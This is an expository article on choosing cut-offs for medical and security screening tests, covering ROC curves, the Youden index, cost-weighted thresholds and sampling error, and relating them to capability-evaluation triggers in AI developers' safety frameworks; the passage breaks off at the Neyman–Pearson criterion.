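# Choosing cut-offs in medical and security screening, and what that offers AI capability triggers

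## What a screening test, an ROC curve and an AI trigger are

A screening test, such as a mammogram, an HIV blood test or an airport baggage scan, sorts a large number of cases into those that need further attention and those that do not. The evidence usually comes in degrees (a pressure, a concentration, a radiologist's level of suspicion), but the decision is yes or no, so someone has to pick a cut-off, the score at or above which a result counts as positive. Companies that build the most capable AI models face a similar decision. They test new models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and a high enough score should lead to stronger safeguards.

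Any cut-off is difficult to choose when the groups it is meant to separate have overlapping readings. Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000), in *Better Decisions through Science*, illustrate this with glaucoma, an eye disease that clinicians can look for by measuring the fluid pressure in the eye. In their simplified version, readings below 10 always mean a healthy eye and readings above 40 always mean disease, but a reading in between can come from either. A cut-off of 10 finds virtually every case but sends many healthy people for treatment they do not need. A cut-off of 20 catches 90% of the sick and wrongly flags half of the healthy. A cut-off of 35 wrongly flags very few healthy people but misses more than half of the sick. Moving the cut-off can reduce either missed cases or false alarms, but only by increasing the other. To reduce both at once, clinicians would need a test whose readings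 overlap less.

### Counting the errors

Suppose a clinic tests 1,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease. The test catches 80% of the sick and wrongly flags 20% of the healthy. The counts are invented, but the percentages come from a mammography illustration in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, by Swets, Dawes and Monahan.

| | Has the disease | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
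| Positive result | 80 | 180 | 260 |
| Negative result | 20 | 720 | 740 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The columns give the figures that describe the test. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-positive rate is the share of people without the disease whom the test flags, here 180 of 900, or 20%. Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom the test does not flag, here 720 of 900, or 80%. Prevalence is the share of the tested group that has the disease, here 10%.

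The rows instead show how likely the disease is given a test result, which is what a patient would want to know. Of the 260 people with a positive result, 80 are ill, so the positive predictive value is 31%. Of the 740 with a negative result, 720 are well, so the negative predictive value is 97%.

*Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) criticizes medical researchers for reporting sensitivity and specificity much more readily than predictive values. It argues that sensitivity and specificity do not inform clinical decisions because they start from knowledge of who is ill, which the doctor lacks. That criticism is fair for a doctor with one patient. But Krupinski (2017), in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Analysis*, gives a reason for the habit, which is that sensitivity and specificity, unlike predictive values, do not depend on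 prevalence. A sensitivity measured in one hospital can therefore be used in another with similar patients, whereas a predictive value can be used there only if the disease is equally common in both.

The dependence is steep. Writing $p$ for prevalence, the positive predictive value is

$$\frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + \text{false-positive rate} \times (1-p)}$$

The rule is shorter when stated in odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, which for this test is 80/20, or 4, so the odds in the table go from 100:900 to 80:180. If only 10 of the 1,000 people have the disease, the same test flags 8 of them and 198 of the 990 healthy people. The odds after a positive result are then 8:198, and the positive predictive value drops from 31% to about 4%. Krupinski gives a milder example, a test with a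 sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80%, where halving the prevalence from 50% to 25% lowers the positive predictive value from 83% to 61%.

The negative predictive value rises as the disease gets rarer. With 10 sick people in 1,000, it reaches 99.7%, mostly because 99% of the group was healthy to begin with. The test still misses one sick person in five.

The clinic could also loosen the cut-off. In the mammography illustration, a more lenient cut-off raises sensitivity from 80% to 95% and the false-positive rate from 20% to 50%. Among the 1,000 people in the table, it would find 15 more of the sick but cause 270 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how bad a missed case is compared with an unnecessary follow-up, which the table doesn't measure.

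### The ROC curve

Each cut-off gives a test a sensitivity and a false-positive rate, which together are called an operating point. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the test's operating points for all possible cut-offs, with the false-positive rate along the bottom and sensitivity up the side.

*The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) gives a real example. One reader rated CT scans from 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-step scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Of these patients, 51 were diseased and 58 were not. The scale allows four cut-offs for calling a scan positive, and the patient counts give an operating point for each.

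| Lowest rating that counts as positive | Diseased patients flagged (of 51) | Healthy patients flagged (of 58) | Sensitivity | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely abnormal | 33 | 2 | 65% | 3% |
| Probably abnormal | 44 | 13 | 86% | 22% |
| Questionable | 46 | 19 | 90% | 33% |
| Probably normal | 48 | 25 | 94% | 43% |

As the cut-off becomes more lenient, each additional detection comes with more false alarms. Moving from the first row to the second finds 11 more diseased patients and adds 11 false alarms, while each later step finds two more patients and adds six false alarms. The slope of the curve reflects this trade-off and is steep at the strict end and flatter towards the lenient end. The cost-weighted method chooses the cut-off at the point where the curve has the right slope.

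A test no better than guessing would trace the diagonal, and a perfect one would pass through the top left corner. The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. Hanley and McNeil show that this area equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient gets a more suspicious rating than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting half. For this reader the area was 0.893, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

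The area under the ROC curve is useful for comparing two tests, but it is a poor way to judge a decision because it averages over cut-offs that nobody would use and leaves out prevalence. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) finds that the main validation studies of pretrial risk tools, which score defendants on how likely they are to commit violence, typically report this area but rarely the positive predictive value at the cut-off in use. Readers therefore cannot see how many of the people flagged as high-risk would never have been violent.

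The curve's name comes from radar, where an operator watching a noisy screen had to decide whether a blip was a plane or only interference. Acoustics Today (2021) credits signal detection theory, the theory of such decisions, to the Electronic Defense Group at the University of Michigan in the 1950s, where Wesley Peterson and Ted Birdsall wrote mathematical papers on ideal detectors. Their colleagues Tanner, Swets and Green applied the ideas to the psychology of the senses. Swets and his co-authors date the first use of the curves to the Second World War, while Krupinski dates it to the early 1950s. Lee Lusted brought the method to radiology in the 1960s. According to Krupinski, researchers after the war had tried to find the best of four imaging techniques for tuberculosis and failed, because radiologists disagreed so much with one another, and with their own earlier readings, that no technique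 proved better than the rest. ROC analysis helps because it separates a reader's ability to distinguish sick and healthy patients from the reader's readiness to say "sick".

### From patients to AI models

An AI capability evaluation is a set of tasks that stands in for a dangerous ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's approach. The developer works out how someone could cause severe harm with a model, builds tasks that require the same abilities, and tests whether the model can score highly on them. It also defines capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which serious misuse becomes possible, and maps them to "some concrete, measurable score". The typical purpose is to argue from a low score that the model cannot cause the harm and so needs no mitigations.

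A trigger attaches an action to the result. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes AI developers' safety frameworks as built largely from "if-then commitments", in which the developer commits to a specific response if a model reaches a predefined capability threshold. The response might be tighter security around the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model, which a thief could copy), limits on who may use the model, or a closer look at it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by the evaluation group METR, finds that most policies compare evaluation results with capability thresholds to decide whether a model has crossed one.

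A capability threshold and a cut-off are different kinds of thing. A capability threshold describes what a model could do in the world. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one from OpenAI's 2025 framework: the model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". No test measures that directly. Researchers can measure, for instance, how far a model gets through a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, but Anterola and colleagues caution that this does not directly estimate success in real cybercrime. A cut-off would be some number of steps in the simulation. Lowering it from twenty to twelve, say, would flag more models without changing what any of them can do.

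Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) names the two separately. It calls its capability thresholds "critical capability levels". Its "alert thresholds" flag that a model may reach such a level before the next full assessment, and they may draw on expert judgement as well as scores. Developers express the line in different ways. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (2025) mentions a test score, a count of software vulnerabilities found from a given list, and performance at high-school level. It urges developers to agree on the line while they design the evaluation, to avoid disputes once results are in.

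With these terms in place, the parts of a screening programme line up with the parts of an AI trigger as follows.

| Screening | AI trigger |
|---|---|
| Patient | Model, or one version of it |
| Disease | Ability at or above the capability threshold |
| Test result | Score on the capability evaluation |
| Treatment or follow-up tests | Stronger safeguards or further assessment |
| Prevalence | Prior probability that this model has the ability |
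| Missed case | Dangerous model released without the safeguards |
| False alarm | Safeguards or delay for a model that did not need them |
| Labelled positives | Almost none |

Some of these matches are loose. Doctors mostly agree on what counts as glaucoma, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their levels for cyber capability differently. Anterola and colleagues note that the same model could meet OpenAI's "High" level and not Google DeepMind's, because OpenAI's describes what a model can do and Google DeepMind's describes the additional harm to expect from it.

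The serious gap is in the last row, labelled positives, which are cases known independently of the test to have the condition. Metz, Starr and Lusted (1976), in *Quantitative Evaluation of Visual Detection Performance in Medicine*, make it a fundamental requirement of ROC analysis that "the true state must be known for each trial". They admit that meeting this requirement can be tedious, since it may take years of following patients up, but they see no way around it. Medicine uses reference standards such as a pathologist's report or, failing that, the verdict of a panel of experts. The equivalent for AI would be independent proof that a particular model can enable severe harm, and nobody can ethically let a biological attack run its course to obtain it. Several developers announced in 2025 that new models had set off early warnings, or that they could not rule out a crossing, but these announcements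 do not fill the gap because an early warning is itself a positive result on the kind of test whose accuracy is in doubt.

An AI developer can fill in the second column of the clinic's table with older and weaker models, which lack the dangerous ability, and so roughly estimate the false-positive rate. The first column, for models that have the ability, is close to empty, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate because it is a fraction of that column's total. For comparison, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which concerns software that scans records of AI test runs for faults, recommends about 100 labelled positives for a useful estimate of sensitivity.

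### Rival views on placing the cut-off

Even with a full table, people disagree about where the cut-off belongs, partly because the harm of a miss is a reason to set it low and the rarity of the target is a reason to set it high. Landy's *Signal Detection Theory* gives the example of an airport baggage screener, who might flag bags on slight evidence because a missed bomb could be a disaster, or require strong evidence because hardly any bags contain one.

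The balanced view puts the cut-off where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest, which gives both error rates equal weight. A second view bases the cut-off on how probable the condition is and how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Swets and colleagues recommend this for diagnosis generally, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies it to the release of AI models. Other practitioners first fix one quantity, such as the highest false-positive rate or the largest number of follow-up examinations they can accept, and take whatever sensitivity results. A more pessimistic view, close to that of *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, is that when the condition is rare enough, a positive result from a single imperfect test is weak evidence and should prompt further inquiry at most. Finally, a developer can try to rule danger out by setting the cut-off low enough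 that a model would probably trip it before reaching the capability threshold, and treating a positive result as a reason to look more closely.

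## Balanced cut-offs and cut-offs weighted by prevalence and cost

The balanced view of cut-offs goes back to 1950, when the statistician W. J. Youden proposed what researchers now call the Youden index. The index is sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which equals sensitivity minus the false-positive rate. On an ROC plot, it is the height of the curve above the diagonal, and the balanced rule picks the cut-off where that height is greatest. For the reader of CT scans described earlier, the four possible cut-offs have indices of 0.61, 0.64, 0.57 and 0.51, from strictest to most lenient. The rule would therefore count a scan as positive if the reader rated it "probably abnormal" or worse.

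### The case for the Youden index

The index requires only the ROC curve. Researchers don't have to estimate how common the disease is or how harmful a missed cancer is, so two groups with the same data will get the same cut-off even if they disagree about both. The index is also easy to report because it is a single number, which is 0 for a test that flags sick and healthy people at the same rate and 1 for a perfect test.

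In *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, Silveira, Rocha and colleagues (2025) recommend the index mainly for judging and comparing tests. They provide one significance test for whether an index is above zero and another for whether two tests differ. They treat an index above zero as the minimum for calling something a diagnostic test. In their bladder cancer example, the commercial test immunoCyt has an index of 0.62, while a pathologist's examination of cells has 0.43. Predictive values would be a poor basis for such comparisons because they change with prevalence.

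They also apply the index to prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a blood test for prostate cancer whose cut-off doctors have debated for decades. At 4.1 nanograms per millilitre, the test detects 20.5% of cancers with a specificity of 93.8%, giving an index of 0.14. Lowering the cut-off to 1.1 raises sensitivity to 83.4% but cuts specificity to 38.9%, giving an index of 0.22. A cut-off of 10.1 has a sensitivity of 0.9% and a specificity of 99.7%, giving an index of 0.01. All three values are poor, and no cut-off would make PSA a good test. The index is well suited to showing this because the question is how well the test separates two groups, not what to do about a particular patient.

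Many researchers also use the index to choose the cut-off that clinicians should work with. Levis, Bhandari and colleagues (2024) report in *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* that this is by far the most common method in studies of depression questionnaires. Every cut-off implies assumptions about a clinic's patients and priorities, as writing down the costs shows, but the index seems to make none. Researchers have a reasonable argument for preferring such a rule, because a published cut-off has to serve clinics that differ in both, and they may know neither.

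### Minimizing the expected cost

For the clinic with 100 sick people among 1,000, loosening the cut-off found 15 more of them but caused 270 more false alarms. That is worthwhile if missing a case is more than 18 times as bad as raising a false alarm (270 divided by 15). If only 10 of the 1,000 are sick, the same change finds 1.5 more of them and causes 297 more false alarms, so a miss has to be more than 198 times as bad to justify it. The Youden index is 0.60 for the stricter cut-off and 0.45 for the lenient one in both populations, so choosing by the index always means choosing the stricter one, however bad a miss is.

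The same reasoning works for any test. Let $\pi$ be the prevalence, $S$ the sensitivity and $F$ the false-positive rate. Let $C_{FN}$ be the cost of a missed case and $C_{FP}$ the cost of a false alarm, each measured against the correct decision. If catching a tumour early adds half a year of life, for example, then missing it costs half a year. The expected cost per person tested is

$$\pi\, C_{FN}\,(1-S) + (1-\pi)\, C_{FP}\, F$$

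The first term is the chance that a person is ill and the test misses it, times the cost of a miss. The second does the same for false alarms.

Now suppose the clinic loosens the cut-off slightly, so that sensitivity rises by $\Delta S$ and the false-positive rate by $\Delta F$. It saves $\pi C_{FN}\,\Delta S$ in missed cases and pays $(1-\pi)C_{FP}\,\Delta F$ in extra false alarms. Loosening pays as long as the saving is larger, and the clinic should stop where the two are equal. The ratio $\Delta S/\Delta F$ is the slope of the ROC curve, so the best operating point is where

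$$\text{slope} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\times\frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FN}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi L}$$

Here $L$ is the cost ratio, the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a false alarm. The steeper the slope, the stricter the cut-off. The formula resolves the baggage screener's dilemma between the harm of a missed bomb and the rarity of bombs by multiplying the cost ratio by the odds that a bomb is present. If the odds of a condition fall tenfold, misses have to become ten times worse relative to false alarms for the best cut-off to stay where it was.

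Swets and colleagues trace the formula to a 1954 paper on signal detection by Peterson, Birdsall and Fox. It had reached medicine by the 1970s. McNeil, Keeler and Adelstein (1975) wrote in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that decision theory offered objective ways to set cut-offs, and that the choice of cut-off would depend on whether the physician was concerned with harm to health or financial cost.

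There is an equivalent rule for a single patient. Suppose the probability that this patient is ill, given the test result, is $p$. Acting costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ on average, because the patient may be healthy, and doing nothing costs $p\,C_{FN}$. Acting is the cheaper choice when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP}+C_{FN}} = \frac{1}{1+L}$$

*Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models* gives an example in which missing a cancer is four times as bad as an unnecessary procedure, so the patient should have the procedure when the risk exceeds 1/(4+1), or 20%. By the same formula, a doctor who treats everyone with a risk of 5% or more is acting as if an untreated case were 19 times as bad as an unneeded treatment.

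This second formula doesn't include prevalence separately because $p$ already accounts for it. In a population where the disease is rare, a patient needs a higher test score to reach a 20% risk. The two rules select the same patients if a higher score always means a higher probability of disease.

*The Optimal Criterion for Positivity in Screening* (National Academies, 2005), an appendix to a report on screening people exposed to radiation, uses the example of a slow-growing cancer to show how far prevalence can move the cut-off. Finding the cancer early adds 0.5 years of life, and a false positive takes away 0.05 years because it may lead to risky surgery, so $L$ is 10. At a prevalence of 10%, the best slope is 0.9, where the test's sensitivity is 80% and its false-positive rate is 17%. At a prevalence of 1%, the best slope is 9.9, where sensitivity is 42% and the false-positive rate is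 1%.

When a cancer is rarer, a stricter cut-off can be better even if it halves sensitivity and the cancer is no less deadly. Suppose 10 people in 1,000 have the cancer. The cut-off that suited the more common disease misses two cancers, losing 1 year of life, and harms 168 healthy people, losing another 8.4 years, for a total of 9.4. The stricter cut-off loses 2.9 years from missed cancers and 0.5 from false positives, for a total of 3.4. Not screening at all would lose 5 years, so a programme that kept the old cut-off for the new population would do more harm than not screening.

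### The cost ratio implied by the Youden index

The Youden index is highest where the ROC curve has a slope of exactly one, because up to that point a small loosening adds more to sensitivity than to the false-positive rate, and beyond it the reverse. A clinic that uses the index has therefore chosen the cut-off that would minimize its expected cost if $(1-\pi)/(\pi L)$ were equal to one, that is, if

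$$L = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}$$

*A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* (Smits, 2010) sets out this result and its awkward consequences. The implied cost ratio is 1 when half the population is ill, 9 at a prevalence of 10%, 99 at 1% and 999 at 0.1%. Nobody chose these ratios, and they change whenever the prevalence does.

This contradicts a widespread belief about the index. According to Smits, Youden himself wrote in his original article that the index "assumes false positives to be as undesirable as false negatives". Zerenner, Manohar and colleagues (2026) repeat the belief in *Context‐Specific Montreal Cognitive Assessment Cutoffs for Cognitive Impairment in Parkinson's Disease*, where they write that the index implicitly gives the two errors equal weight. In their data, clinicians diagnosed dementia at 2.3% of patient visits. At that prevalence, choosing a dementia cut-off with the index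 amounts to treating a missed case as about 42 times as bad as a false alarm.

The confusion comes from mixing up rates and people. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of the false-positive rate. But if 10 people in 1,000 are ill, a point of sensitivity represents 0.1 ill people, while a point of the false-positive rate represents 9.9 healthy people. Weighing the two points equally therefore means accepting 99 false alarms to avoid one miss.

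A rule that gives each missed case and each false alarm the same weight would maximize the share of correct decisions, but it would be useless for most screening. When 99% of people are healthy, a clinic can be right 99% of the time by never flagging anyone, and such a rule will flag almost no one.

Smits illustrates the problem with two invented groups of 120 people, one with a prevalence of 25% and the other of 75%, and a test with the same sensitivity and specificity in both. The decision-maker considers a miss and a false alarm equally bad. Smits compares three possible cut-offs using a statistic that accounts for prevalence and this preference. By that statistic, the strictest cut-off is best in the first group and the middle one is best in the second. By the Youden index, the middle one is best in both. To justify using the Youden index, the decision-maker would have to believe that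 a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm in the first group and only a third as bad in the second. Smits gives the example of lung cancer, which is more common in men than in women, and finds it hard to imagine an oncologist who cares more about a missed tumour in one sex than in the other.

Smits does not reject the index altogether. In a health system that screens a population where the disease is rare, a positive result often leads only to a doctor's visit, so false alarms do little harm and a high $L$ is appropriate. Where the disease is common, a positive result may lead straight to an invasive procedure, so a low $L$ makes sense. The implied cost ratio therefore at least moves in the right direction as prevalence changes. This is a fair defence, but it relies on the true cost ratio being close to the odds against the disease. A clinic can check that only by estimating the costs,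 which the index was supposed to make unnecessary. Smits's own objection is to using the index by default. For a test still in development, when costs and prevalence may be unknown, Smits recommends reporting the area under the ROC curve and not setting a cut-off yet.

A cost-weighted cut-off is more lenient than the balanced one only if $L$ exceeds $(1-\pi)/\pi$, so it can be stricter even for someone who worries a great deal about missed cases. Suppose a miss is 100 times as bad as a false alarm and one person in 1,000 is ill. The balanced cut-off would be right if a miss were 999 times as bad, so using the actual ratio of 100 makes the cut-off stricter.

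### A worked example

Suppose test scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0 in people without the condition, a mean of 2 in people with it, and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups. This is a good test, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.92, slightly above that of the CT reader.

The slope of the ROC curve at a cut-off $c$ is the height of the positives' bell curve at $c$ divided by the height of the negatives':

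$$\text{slope} = \frac{e^{-(c-2)^2/2}}{e^{-c^2/2}} = e^{2c-2}$$

Taking logarithms gives the best cut-off for any desired slope:

$$c = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(\text{slope})$$

When the slope is one, the logarithm is zero, so the Youden cut-off is 1, halfway between the two means. At that cut-off, sensitivity is 84% and the false-positive rate is 16%. *Finding the Optimal Threshold of a Parametric ROC Curve* (Hwang, Hung and colleagues, 2018) derives a general formula of this kind and tabulates the same cut-off and sensitivity for these two distributions.

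In the next table, $L$ is 100 and the prevalence varies. Costs are per 1,000 people tested, in units of one false alarm, so each missed case adds 100. The last two columns give the cost of flagging everyone and the cost of flagging no one, regardless of test results.

| Prevalence | Best cut-off | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | Cost at best cut-off | Cost at Youden cut-off | Cost of flagging everyone | Cost of flagging no one |
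|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 | 97% | 43% | 579 | 944 | 950 | 5,000 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 84% | 16% | 316 | 316 | 990 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 2.15 | 44% | 1.6% | 72 | 174 | 999 | 100 |

At a prevalence of 1%, the balanced (Youden) cut-off does very well only because the odds against the condition, 99 to 1, happen to nearly match the true cost ratio of 100. At 5%, the best slope is 0.19 and the best cut-off falls to 0.17. Compared with the balanced cut-off, the clinic then misses 1.7 cases per 1,000 people instead of 7.9 and raises 411 false alarms instead of 151, and the total cost drops by almost two-fifths. The balanced cut-off costs 944 units at this prevalence, hardly less than the 950 it would cost to skip the test and send everyone for follow-up.

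At a prevalence of 0.1%, the best slope is 9.99 and the cut-off rises to 2.15. This is above the average score of people who have the condition, so the test misses more than half of them. The balanced rule would catch 84% of them, but it would also flag 158 healthy people for every 1,000 tested. Its total cost would be 174, compared with 100 for flagging no one, so using the test with this cut-off would be worse than not using it at all, even though its area is 0.92.

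Some readers will find a sensitivity of 44% unacceptable for a serious condition, probably because they think a miss is much more than 100 times as bad as a false alarm. With $L$ at 10,000 and the same prevalence, the best cut-off is −0.15, which catches 98% of cases and flags 56% of healthy people. One attraction of the cost-weighted approach is that people who disagree about a cut-off can find out whether they disagree about $L$, the prevalence or the test.

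Misjudging $L$ by a factor of two adds little to the cost in this example. Suppose that $L$ is really 100 in the 5% row. If the clinic takes it to be 50, it sets the cut-off at 0.52 and the cost is 632 units, 9% more than the minimum. If the clinic takes it to be 200, the cost is 615 units, 6% more than the minimum. The Youden cut-off, which at this prevalence amounts to assuming that $L$ is 19, costs 63% more than the minimum. This supports Smits's argument that decision-makers do not need an exact cost ratio, and that even a rough judgement about which error is more important to avoid is useful.

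The simple formula assumes that the two groups have the same spread. Hwang and colleagues show that with unequal spreads the equation becomes quadratic. It can then have two solutions, one that minimizes the expected cost and one that maximizes it, so an analyst has to check which is which. Real scores also may not be normally distributed. This matters most when the slope is extreme, because the best cut-off then lies in the tail of a distribution, where there are few observations to show its shape.

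### Net benefit and decision curves

Medical researchers often express the same trade-off as a benefit. They take the number of true positives and subtract the false positives, after discounting the false positives by how little each one matters. With $n$ people tested and a threshold probability $p_t$, the risk at which a patient or doctor would just choose to act, the formula is

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}$$

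The weight $p_t/(1-p_t)$ is $1/L$. Net benefit therefore equals the prevalence minus the expected cost measured in missed cases, so the cut-off that maximizes net benefit also minimizes expected cost. *Decision curve analysis apropos of choice of preferable treatment positioning* traces the idea to Peirce, who scored predictions by assigning a profit to each true positive and a loss to each false one.

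In the 5% row of the table, the best cut-off has a net benefit of 44.2 per 1,000 people, so the clinic does as well as if it had found 44.2 of the 50 cases with no false alarms. The net benefit is 40.6 for the Youden cut-off and 40.5 for flagging everyone. Flagging no one always has a net benefit of zero, so in the 0.1% row the Youden cut-off, at −0.7 per 1,000, is worse than flagging no one.

A decision curve plots net benefit against the threshold probability to avoid having to agree on one cost ratio. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a paper on software that screens for opioid misuse, covers threshold probabilities from 5% to 50%, which correspond to cost ratios from 19 down to 1. The plot also has lines for treating everyone and treating no one. A test is worth using at a given threshold only if its curve lies above both.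 If it does so at every threshold that a sensible clinician might hold, clinicians can adopt the test without agreeing on a threshold, although they may still want different cut-offs.

A decision curve still requires knowing the prevalence. The counts of true and false positives must come from a sample in which the condition is as common as it will be in practice, or the analyst must reweight them. Many studies recruit a large share of sick people because a random sample would contain too few. An unweighted decision curve from such a study would make the test look more useful than it is.

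### Cut-offs that nobody chose

The mathematics has been available since 1954, yet many fields do not use it. Swets (1992), in *The Science of Choosing the Right Decision Threshold in High-Stakes Diagnostics*, complained that practitioners in many important areas did not appreciate even the idea that a cut-off should be adjusted to the situation. His two examples were blood tests for HIV and inspections for dangerous flaws in aircraft. Swets and colleagues returned to both eight years later and found little improvement.

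The makers of the HIV tests picked the cut-offs themselves and seem to have published no reasons. Three widely used tests had quite different operating points. One had a sensitivity of 95% and a false-positive rate of 17%, while another, equally accurate overall, had 92% and 5%. It is hard to see why a regulator would approve both for the same use, since a clinic switching from the second to the first would more than triple its false alarms to detect three more of every hundred infected people.

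The cut-offs also stayed the same when clinics began using the tests to diagnose people. Manufacturers had set them for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. In diagnosis, a false alarm means further tests and perhaps weeks of fear. Infection rates also ranged from about 30 per 100,000 among low-risk blood donors to about 45,000 per 100,000 among visitors to methadone clinics. If a false alarm and a missed infection were equally harmful, Swets and colleagues calculate, the best slope would be about 3,000 for the donors and nearly 1 for the clinic visitors. Equal harm is implausible for HIV, but a different ratio of harms would change both slopes by the same factor. The best slope would still be thousands of times steeper for the donors than for the clinic visitors, so a single cut-off cannot suit both groups.

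Aircraft inspectors each used their own cut-off. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where 121 technicians examined them for cracks with ultrasound and 133 with eddy currents, an electromagnetic method. The technicians' false-positive rates ranged from zero to almost 100%. Some of this variation reflected skill, which differed greatly between bases, but it also shows that nobody had told the technicians how much evidence they needed before reporting a crack. Inspectors face the same dilemma as baggage screeners, because cracks are rare but lives are at stake. Swets and colleagues found no sign that the industry had worked out how to balance missed cracks against false alarms, or had even responded to the study's results.

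Cockpit alarms failed in a different way. Airlines and other buyers of collision and wind-shear warnings commonly specified a high sensitivity without mentioning false alarms, and manufacturers built what they asked for. Collision warnings distracted pilots and air traffic controllers so much that the US aviation regulator at one point ordered airlines to switch the devices off.

Commercial weather forecasters, by contrast, had adopted the 1954 formula by the mid-1970s. Swets and colleagues say they cannot explain why meteorologists adopted it and materials scientists did not. One possible reason, which they do not discuss, is that forecasters find out the next day whether they were right, and their customers can often put a price on each error. Aircraft inspectors have neither advantage. Finding out for certain which specimens contain cracks requires cutting them all up, so they can't be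 used to test the next group of inspectors.

The cost-weighted rule rarely appears in the medical literature. Hwang and colleagues give the usual explanation, which is that costs are hard to obtain. Many screening programmes avoid this difficulty by fixing one error rate in advance. Another obstacle is that stating the costs invites criticism. Swets and colleagues observe that no court has ever said how many harmless people a hospital should detain to avoid releasing one who turns violent. They argue that every cut-off implies some view of the costs anyway, and that other people can challenge and improve that view only if someone has stated it.

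Unstated views about costs can also differ more than people suspect. In a survey they cite, directors of AIDS counselling and testing centres said how likely an infection would have to be before they would discuss a shorter life expectancy with a patient. A quarter would do so above a probability of 15%, and half would wait until it reached 95%. Converted into cost ratios, these thresholds differ by a factor of more than 100. AI developers who set a trigger without stating costs could disagree just as widely without noticing. Stating a cost ratio and a prior probability is harder for a developer with a new model, however, than for a clinic.

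### "Optimal" cut-offs from small samples

Both rules assume the ROC curve is known. In practice, researchers estimate it from a sample, and they often use the same sample to choose the best cut-off and to report how well it performs. Levis and colleagues tested the effect of this practice by pooling data from 100 studies of the PHQ-9, a nine-question depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 27. The pool contained 44,503 people, of whom 4,541 had major depression according to a diagnostic interview. Treating this pool as the whole population, they found that the Youden index was highest at a cut-off of 8. They then drew 1,000 random samples at each of several sizes and used the same rule to choose a cut-off for each sample.

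| People per sample | Range of "optimal" cut-offs | Samples that chose 8 | Samples that chose 7, 8 or 9 | Average overstatement of sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 to 21 | 17% | 45% | 6.4 percentage points |
| 1,000 | 5 to 11 | 33% | 79% | 1.8 percentage points |

A cut-off of 2 would flag almost anyone who had slept badly, and a cut-off of 21 would miss most people with major depression. Yet all the samples came from the same population, and the differences between them were due to chance. Real studies are closer to the top row than the bottom one. The 100 studies in the pool had a median of 194 participants and 28 cases of depression. When such studies produce different cut-offs, researchers often conclude that their group of patients needs its own cut-off. Levis and colleagues argue that many of these differences are probably noise.

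The samples overstated sensitivity because each sample's cut-off was the one that happened to perform best in its own data. Specificity stayed within one percentage point of the true value on average, partly because every sample contained far more people without depression than with it. When Levis and colleagues fixed the cut-off at 8 in advance, the average estimates of both sensitivity and specificity were about right, even in samples of 100. The bias came from choosing and evaluating a cut-off on the same few cases. Researchers can avoid it by fixing the cut-off before looking at the data or by testing it on new data.

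Sampling error is probably one reason published cut-offs for the same test can differ so much. The Montreal Cognitive Assessment, for example, is a 30-point test on which low scores indicate impairment. Zerenner and colleagues list earlier recommended cut-offs for dementia in people with Parkinson's disease that range from 9 to 25. Some of this variation is legitimate, because the studies had different patients and purposes. In Zerenner and colleagues' own data, the Youden index gives a cut-off of 23 for dementia. A rule designed for estimating how common dementia is, which makes the number of people flagged match the number diagnosed, gives 17.

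Levis and colleagues tested only the Youden index, but weighting by cost would not remove the instability and could make it worse. The weighted rule depends on the slope of the ROC curve at a particular point. When the condition is rare or the cost ratio is extreme, that point lies near one end of the curve, where a few cases determine its shape. A clinic can reduce the problem by assuming a smooth form for the two distributions, as in the worked example, but it cannot check that assumption where it matters most. A random sample of 100 people from the PHQ-9 pool contained about ten with depression, which was too few to locate the cut-off to within ten points on a 27-point scale, and AI developers have fewer labelled positives than that.

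## Fixing one error rate or the workload in medical screening

Patients, doctors and finance ministries would disagree about how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer, and no measurement could settle the disagreement. Many screening programmes therefore choose a cut-off without specifying that number. They limit the false-positive rate or the number of follow-up examinations, then find as many cases as the limit allows.

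### The Neyman–Pearson criterion

When the limit applies to an error rate, statisticians call this approach the Neyman–Pearson criterion, after Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who worked out the theory in the 1930s. Kalan and Kpotufe (2024), in *Distribution-Free Rates in Neyman-Pearson Classification*, describe it as minimizing the error on one class of cases while keeping the error on the other class at or below a chosen level $\alpha$. With $S$ for sensitivity and $F$ for the false-positive rate, a screening programme would

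$$\text{maximize } S \quad \text{subject to} \quad F \le \alpha$$

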